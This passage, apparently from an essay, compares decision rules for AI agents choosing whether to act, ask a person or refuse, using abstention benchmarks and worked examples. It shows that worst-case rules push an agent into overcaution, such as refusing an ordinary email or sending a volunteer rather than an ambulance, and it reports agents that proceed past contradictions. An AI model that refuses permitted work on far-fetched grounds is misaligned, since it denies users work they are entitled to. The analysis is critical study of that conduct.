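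A checkpoint at the works could block the flush until the agent had read the delivery log or tested the water. This addresses the 74% directly, because the agent would not have to remember a warning during its task. But designers still have to decide what counts as verified. If the checkpoint only required sensor readings that matched ordinary deposits, a contaminant with the same readings would pass. Handing the decision to a person also requires someone to be available, which was not guaranteed for Waymo's cars during the power cut.

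In another study from about the same time, Luo and colleagues adapted existing tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering so that some tasks became impossible. For instance, the item to buy might be missing, or the question might rest on a false premise. They measured whether an agent stopped and how quickly. Speed matters because an agent that keeps trying may take a harmful step before it gives up.

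### Whether more reasoning helps

Language models often do better when they work through a problem in writing before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought, but it is less clear that this teaches them when to hold back. AbstentionBench, an earlier test from 2025, used 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds. According to Liu and colleagues, neither larger models nor chain-of-thought solved the problem, and even leading models trained to reason at length struggled. The questions required only an answer or a refusal, so the test could not reveal harm done before the model answered or refused.

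Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tested longer reasoning on questions involving Knightian uncertainty, including forecasts of one-off events, invented situations, open-ended dilemmas and dealings with unpredictable opponents. In one dilemma, a 35-year-old single parent and a 65-year-old senior physician with identical clinical profiles both need a hospital's only ventilator. A few steps of reasoning can help a model set out the main considerations, but after fifteen it may drift between them and give a less coherent answer. Extra steps don't cause this problem in a multiplication such as 47 × 83, because they lead to the same product.

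Bogdan's explanation concerns an agent that doesn't know how far to trust its own evidence. The agent learns something about the world from each clue it considers, but also becomes more committed to a view of how reliable its beliefs are. In Bogdan's model, this commitment is a drawback that eventually outweighs what the agent learns if extreme levels of reliability are likely enough. The best policy is then to stop after a few of the strongest clues. Under stricter conditions, this policy is identical to "take-the-best", a rule of thumb studied by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in which the agent decides based on the first strong clue that favors one option.

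To test the prediction, Bogdan gave seven models 45 questions, including controls with definite answers. Bogdan instructed the models to write no reasoning, about 3, 7 or 15 steps, or any number of steps. Each model answered every question five times under each instruction, for 7,875 responses in all. Bogdan had specified in advance that the prediction would pass only if accuracy dropped by more than 6 percentage points. The estimated drop on the uncertain questions was 17.3 points, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 25.5, and the controls showed no such drop.

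The effect was clear in the more capable of the five open models, but absent or reversed in the two weakest. The two leading commercial systems showed only a tendency toward the effect, so the experiment is weak evidence about the models that companies are most likely to use for important decisions. "Accuracy" also depends on how someone scores answers to questions like the ventilator dilemma, which has no settled solution.

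The experiment measured the quality of answers and not whether the models knew when to withhold them, which is a more basic limit for an agent that has to choose between acting and asking. Bogdan also says that uncertainty about one's own reliability is only one part of Knightian uncertainty. That part does not include the possibility of a cause the agent hasn't considered. At the works, fifteen steps of reasoning about deposits and valves could make the agent more confident in the wrong explanation, as more sensor readings did. But one of those steps might be to consider whether anything else could produce the pattern, and an agent that stopped at its first strong clue would never reach that step.

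### Triggers from the designers' list

A test like AgentAbstain can only contain triggers that its designers know how to create. Liu and colleagues chose eight kinds of trigger and used an automated process to write the tasks. The process can produce new tasks on demand, so a model can't do well by memorizing old ones, but every new task still uses one of the eight kinds.

The pairing also requires the two halves to differ in something the agent can discover, because otherwise no agent could tell them apart and the test would be unfair. A contaminant that gives exactly the same readings as ordinary deposits and leaves no other trace in any log or sensor could therefore never be a trigger, though that is when an agent most needs a rule that works without a warning sign.

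The tests do give some indirect evidence about novelty, because a trigger that the designers know well may still be new to the model. An agent that stopped reliably for all eight kinds of trigger might also have learned a general habit of checking, which could help with a ninth. The current results offer little support for such a general habit. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 97% of the pairs with insufficient tools but only 33% of those with ambiguous actions, so its skill with one kind of gap is a poor guide to its skill with another.

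Researchers could test this more directly by training an agent to hold back for seven of the eight kinds and measuring how it does on the eighth. A large drop would show that its caution depended on having seen similar cases. A small drop would be encouraging, although the eighth kind would still be one that somebody had thought of. For now, low scores are better evidence of how an agent would handle new kinds of problem than high scores would be, because an agent that proceeds after two records contradict each other in plain text is unlikely to stop for a contaminant that leaves only a faint trace in its readings.

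## Whether robust rules choose better than expected loss

In the water-treatment example, the agent avoided flushing a contaminant through the pipes when it used minimax regret, but not when it used expected loss. The comparison is unfair because the example was designed to include a contaminant. At a works where contaminants never occurred, always flushing would have a lower average loss than always asking. A better test is to use problems that weren't invented to make a point about the rules, and researchers have tried several rules on a few such problems.

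### RDM and info-gap theory on one climate problem

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, used both RDM and info-gap theory to compare paths for greenhouse gas emissions. In their study, the climate might change abruptly after passing an unknown threshold, which policymakers could learn about over time. The two methods led to "similar but not identical" recommendations.

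Hall and colleagues list three differences between info-gap theory and RDM. Analysts do the steps in a different order, starting from an estimate in info-gap theory and from a plan in RDM. Info-gap theory measures the potential for gains (opportuneness) separately from robustness, whereas RDM analysts often use regret, which counts a missed gain as a loss. The methods also handle rough probabilities differently.

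The agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can check yet which path was best, and both methods use the same climate model, so they both miss whatever it leaves out. Sniedovich attacked a draft of the study in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). The draft compared four strategies across only 2,662 possible values of the uncertain quantities. A computer can easily check all 10,648 results, so there was little reason to limit the info-gap analysis to values near the estimate.

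Sniedovich also objected to the draft's statement that neither method strictly ranks the options, arguing that Ben-Haim tells people to choose the most robust one. Sniedovich and the draft are each partly right, because info-gap theory ranks the options only after someone sets the requirement they must meet.

### How many animals to test

Troffaes and Gosling compared the rules, including expected loss, on a smaller problem in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*. Inspectors at a border must decide how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250. Testing 10 animals costs 81,000 units, and the cost rises steeply with the number tested. If any animal tests positive, the authorities kill the herd, which costs 100,000. If an infected herd gets through, the outbreak costs 10 million. Nobody knows the chance that an animal is infected.

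| Rule | What the inspectors supply | Animals to test |
|---|---|---:|
| Expected loss | Average infection chance of 0.02% | 2 |
| Expected loss | Average infection chance of 0.08% | 6 |
| Expected loss | Average infection chance of 0.16% | 10 |
| Info-gap theory | Largest acceptable expected loss of 3 million | 10 |
| Maximality | Infection chance between 0 and 0.148% | Any number from 1 to 10 |

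With an average infection chance of 0.16%, minimising expected loss selects 10 tests, for an expected loss of almost exactly 3 million. Info-gap theory with a loss limit of 3 million also selects 10 tests, which stay within the limit up to an infection chance of 0.148%. Troffaes and Gosling don't find this agreement surprising, because the inputs express a similar amount of uncertainty. The inputs clearly matter more than the rule here, since minimising expected loss selects only 2 tests if the inspectors start from 0.02% instead.

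Info-gap theory provably agrees, in some cases, with the rule that minimizes the highest expected loss over a credal set. The two rules choose the same option at horizon $h$ if the lowest worst-case expected loss that any option can achieve at $h$ equals the acceptable loss and would rise if $h$ grew any further.

At the works, a loss limit of 5 corresponds to a horizon of 0.18. At that horizon, the worst-case expected loss is 5 for asking and 20 for acting, so both rules select asking. The rules can disagree only if the limit and the horizon don't correspond, as when one person allows an error of one percentage point and another allows a loss of 5.

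The second condition fails at a limit of 10, because the loss from refusing stays at 10 however large $h$ becomes. At a horizon of 0.68, asking and refusing both have a worst case of 10, so they tie under the worst-case rule, but refusing ranks higher under info-gap theory. Troffaes and Gosling favor the info-gap answer in a similar example, but there the more robust option is never worse than the alternative, whereas at the works refusing is worse than asking at every fault rate below 70%.

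### A learning program with a wrong forecast

Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, tested the rules in a program that learns from experience. In each round, the program receives a possibly wrong forecast of the conditions it will face, given as a probability distribution. It chooses an action, then sees the actual conditions and a noisy reward.

A program that maximizes expected reward trusts the forecast. Distributionally robust optimization instead considers every distribution within a set distance of the forecast, and picks the action whose worst expected reward is highest. It therefore needs to know roughly how wrong the forecast might be. Robust satisficing needs a target reward, $\tau$. The program calculates each action's "fragility", which is the smallest non-negative $k$ that satisfies

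$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{reward}] \ge \tau - k\,\Delta(P,P_0) \quad \text{for every distribution } P$$

where $P_0$ is the forecast and $\Delta$ is the distance between two distributions. It picks the action with the lowest fragility, whose reward falls most slowly below the target as the forecast gets worse.

In an artificial test, the forecast was centered on 2 with a variance of 1, while the true conditions were centered on 0 with a variance of 25. Only one action reached the target under the true conditions. Robust satisficing chose that action, but maximizing expected reward did not. Distributionally robust optimization chose it when given the exact distance between the forecast and the true conditions, but chose worse actions when given a third of that distance or three times that distance.

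The second test used a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, who estimate the carbohydrates in each meal before the program chooses an insulin dose. The target was a blood glucose level within 10 mg/dl of 112.5. Distributionally robust optimization could do better than robust satisficing when it was given the exact size of the error in the estimates, but robust satisficing did better when the size given was too large or too small.

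The insulin example supports the advice to use whichever limit people can defend, because a doctor can state a safe glucose range more easily than a range of plausible errors in counting carbohydrates. But Saday and colleagues scored the programs mainly by how far they fell short of the target, which favors a rule designed to reach it. They also gave every program a complete list of possible conditions, so the experiments show how the rules cope with wrong probabilities but not how they cope when the list omits a condition.

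### Measures of robustness that disagree

Fragility and info-gap robustness are both versions of robust satisficing, but they can choose different options. Suppose the largest acceptable expected loss at the works is 3.25. The table compares acting and asking on four measures, two of which count fault rates between 0 and 8%.

| Measure | Act | Ask | Selects |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Error in the 2% estimate before the loss exceeds 3.25 | 0.0125 | 0.005 | Act |
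| Fragility (lower is better) | 99 | 10 | Ask |
| Share of fault rates at which the loss is at most 3.25 | 41% | 31% | Act |
| Share of fault rates at which the option is the best one | 42% | 58% | Ask |

The measures in the first and third rows record only whether an option meets the limit. Fragility also reflects how far the option misses it, and acting misses it by much more when the valves are worse than expected. The last measure ignores the limit and compares the options with each other. If the limit is 5, asking does best on all four measures. Because the measures can disagree, a designer who calls an option "robust" should say which measure it did well on and check the others.

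### A hidden probability

Robust satisficing began as a practical method. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) proposed it as a standard of rational choice for cases where maximizing expected utility may be "self-deceptive". Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine this claim as RDM researchers apply it to long-term policy. They point out that nobody can judge the rule by its record, because the policies it recommends will take decades or longer to show their results. A rule used by an agent that handles thousands of alarms is easier to judge this way, because the agent's designers learn within days how most of its choices turned out.

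The case for robustness starts from the intuition that the best option under one's best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. Mogensen and Thorstad show that the same concern counts against several rules for credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. Maximality can keep an option because of a single distribution, no matter how many others favor something else. The worst-case rule uses only the most pessimistic distribution for each option.

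But the intuition seems to depend on an option doing well under *more* of the distributions, and counting them requires deciding how much each one matters. The table gives equal weight to every percentage point between 0 and 8%. If that means each fault rate is equally likely, the overall chance of a fault is 4%, and the robust rule relies on a single probability, which it was meant to avoid. At 4%, minimizing expected loss already leads to asking (3.4 against 4.0).

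Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply, which is that poor evidence may justify only a vague opinion. In that case, no distribution in the set is the true one, and a measure of the set's size is not a probability. They aren't sure this will persuade people, partly because RDM researchers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct probabilities exist. The reply fails when analysts count futures instead of distributions, as they usually do in RDM, because exactly one future will happen.

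This worry, like Sniedovich's objection to info-gap theory, does not apply when one option succeeds in every case where the other does. Asking does better on this measure at a limit of 5, and acting does better at 3.25, whatever the weights. But the weights do matter when choosing between the two ways of flushing at an uncertain pressure.

### Good enough or best

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a robust option should be good enough under many distributions rather than best under many. They answer with an analogy to voting, in which each distribution in the set is a voter. Counting the distributions under which an option is best resembles plurality voting, where each voter names one favorite. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, where each voter approves every acceptable candidate.

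Under plurality voting, similar options can split the vote. With fault rates from 0 to 8%, asking the engineer beats flushing now by 58% to 42%. Now add a second engineer, with a loss of 2.72 under fouling and 17.72 under a valve fault. The second engineer is the best choice between 3.2% and 5.6%, and the first is best above that. Flushing now gets 40% of the votes and each engineer gets 30%, so adding a second person to ask makes the agent flush without asking. Under approval voting with an expected-loss limit of 5, both engineers are acceptable at every rate in the range, while flushing now is acceptable only up to 5%, so either engineer beats flushing. Mogensen and Thorstad make the same argument with a carbon tax that wins when two versions of a rival policy split the vote.

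This is a good reason to aim for a good enough option rather than the best one when the options are similar, as they often are for an agent with many tools. A designer still needs another way to decide where to set the limit.

Mogensen and Thorstad also mention the argument that an option which does well in every known future is more likely to avoid catastrophe in an unknown one. They are not sure they would endorse it, and they find no clear evidence that researchers on deep uncertainty recommend robust satisficing for this reason. The argument holds at the works, but like the catch-all, it depends on the unlisted danger coming from the flush and not from the delay.

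### Robust rules as shortcuts

On a rival view, expected loss remains the standard, and robust methods are shortcuts for meeting it. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* distinguishes what makes a choice right from the procedure a person should follow to find it. Someone who acts out of love for their family may do more good than someone who calculates the value of each kindness, even if acts are right because of how much good they do. Similarly, an institution may have a lower expected loss if it uses RDM than if it tries to calculate that loss directly.

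The paper gives several reasons to expect this. A full probability model of a deeply uncertain problem can cost more than most institutions can afford, and reputable consultants often refuse to build one because they could not make it reliable. A complicated model may also predict worse than a simple one when data are sparse.

Both views imply that an agent should stop using robust rules once it can estimate the probabilities well enough. If the rules are shortcuts, the agent no longer needs them, and supporters of robust satisficing as a standard recommend it only where probability estimates are poor. The two views give different advice when the evidence stays poor but computing power is not a limit. Those who see robust rules as shortcuts would then have the agent calculate expected loss in full, using its best guess at the probabilities. Supporters of robust satisficing would object that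 the result still depends on a guess.

On the shortcut view, the methods also have to be worth their cost. They are slow and expensive, and the paper describes them as suited to institutions with high stakes. Here the institution is the company that designs the agent. One alarm at one plant would hardly justify a study, but many plants may use the same agent. Suppose a study costs 10,000 units and lowers the average loss by 1 unit per alarm. If 200 plants use the agent and each has 100 alarms a year, the study pays for itself in six months.

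### Gaps that more data cannot fill

Unlimited computing power would not always produce a trustworthy probability. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses problems that collecting more cases would not solve, because some of the data are missing. In a US election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without any assumption about the people who did not respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Polling more people with the same response rate would not narrow that range.

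The same can happen with alarm records. Suppose the operators found the cause of 90% of past alarms, and valve faults caused 2% of those alarms. If they know nothing about the other 10%, the overall fault rate could be from 1.8% to 11.8%. The highest expected loss is 11.8 for flushing and 4.2 for asking, so an agent using a worst-case rule would ask. If an analyst assumed the unexplained alarms were like the rest, they would put the fault rate at 2%, and the agent would flush.

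A weaker assumption can also change the answer. If the fault rate among unexplained alarms is at most 12%, the overall rate is at most 3.0%, and the worst-case rule selects flushing (3.0 against 3.3). The data alone cannot establish whether 12% is a fair limit, because that depends on why the causes went unrecorded. For example, the operators may have stopped investigating once a flush cleared the problem, which would make faults rarer among those alarms.

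Dominitz and Manski also predict that the current kind of machine learning will not become better than people at choosing such assumptions, though they allow that a new approach might. This prediction is much less well supported than their mathematics. They reviewed published methods for filling in missing data, most of which assume that the missing cases resemble the recorded ones, but did not test whether an AI model could reason about why the data were missing. A capable agent might also avoid the problem by collecting a different kind of data, such as inspections of the valves behind the unexplained alarms.

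### Disasters that anyone can imagine

Critics often say that worst-case rules make people too cautious. Savage criticized Wald's criterion for this in 1951, but one extreme state can also determine what Savage's own rule, minimax regret, recommends. Anyone who can add a state to the list can make either rule reject almost any action by giving that action a loss of a million in the new state.

If one person lists a disaster that follows from acting, another can add an equally large one that follows from refusing, and then the worst-case rule can't choose between acting and refusing. For the rule to be useful, designers have to leave some imaginable states off the list and justify doing so.

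Dominitz and Manski think a large part of intelligence is the ability to make a realistic list of possibilities. They warn against both certainty without a credible basis and a "nihilist" list so long that it ignores credible information. They admit that the difficulty then becomes deciding what "realistic" means. Decision theory offers little help with this because it takes the list as given and studies "known unknowns".

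Judging a state too implausible to include means roughly judging its probability. That judgment also has to depend on the loss, because designers who drop every state below a fixed probability will sometimes drop the one that matters most. At the works, a chance of one in 10,000 is small enough to ignore if flushing would lose 1,000, but not if it would lose 100,000, where the break-even probability is about one in 83,000.

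### A routine email and an emergency call

Two further cases show how much this judgment affects each rule. In the first, a user asks an agent to email a meeting agenda to ten colleagues, and somebody imagines a chain of events leading from the email to a death. Asking the user for confirmation offers no protection, because the user would not foresee those events either.

| Option | Nothing wrong | Far-fetched disaster |
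|---|---:|---:|
| Act (send it to all ten) | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Refuse | 5 | 5 |
| Hedge (send it to one colleague first) | 2 | 100,000 |
| Ask the user to confirm | 1 | 1,000,001 |

In the second case, an agent answers emergency calls in a district with one ambulance. A caller says a man has collapsed and is not breathing. The agent puts the chance of cardiac arrest at 60% and the chance of a false alarm at 40%. It can send the ambulance, refuse, send only a volunteer with a defibrillator, or spend three minutes consulting a human dispatcher. Its model leaves out the possibility that the call is a false alarm and a second patient needs the ambulance.

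| Option | Cardiac arrest | False alarm | False alarm and a second patient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Act (send the ambulance) | 0 | 20 | 500 |
| Refuse | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge (send a volunteer) | 200 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask a dispatcher | 300 | 5 | 5 |

The next table compares the rules with the unlisted state included. For expected loss, that state has a probability of 1% at the works, one in a billion for the email and 5% for the call. In the credal sets, its probability is at most 1%, one in a million and 5% respectively, the chance of a valve fault ranges from 0 to 4%, and the chance of a cardiac arrest ranges from 30% to 90%. For info-gap theory, the initial estimate for the unlisted state is zero, and the limits on the expected loss are 5, 1 and 50, in the same order.

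| Rule | Water-treatment works | Email | Emergency call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with a catch-all | Ask | Act | Act |
| Worst-case loss | Refuse | Refuse | Hedge |
| Minimax regret | Ask | Refuse | Hedge |
| Highest expected loss over a credal set | Ask | Act | Act |
| Info-gap theory | Ask | Act | Act |

The worst-case criterion and minimax regret give poor advice in both new cases. An agent that refuses to send an agenda would refuse every email, since anyone can invent a similar chain of events for any of them. Sending only a volunteer to a probable cardiac arrest is worse, because the delay may kill the patient. Neither rule is simply cautious, though, because both count the harm from delay and select the ambulance if the second patient is left off the list. A fixed instruction to ask when unsure would have an expected loss of 182 on this call, against 8 for sending the ambulance.

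The other rules do better because they use information about how likely the unlisted state is or how much loss is acceptable, and they do badly if that information is poor. If the credal set for the email allows a disaster probability of one in 100,000, the agent sends the agenda to one colleague first. If the largest acceptable loss for the call is 150 instead of 50, an agent using info-gap theory chooses the volunteer, because that choice keeps the loss within the limit whatever the chance of a second patient. A higher limit leads to a worse choice here, as it did at the works.

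Still, the designers don't need precise numbers in the new cases. Sending the email has a lower expected loss than refusing unless the chance of disaster is above about five in a million. Sending the ambulance is better than sending the volunteer unless the chance of a false alarm with a second patient is above about 19%. Most people would be confident that both chances are well below these thresholds. At the works, however, the break-even point is 0.12%, and an engineer could reasonably put the chance of an unlisted cause on either side of it.
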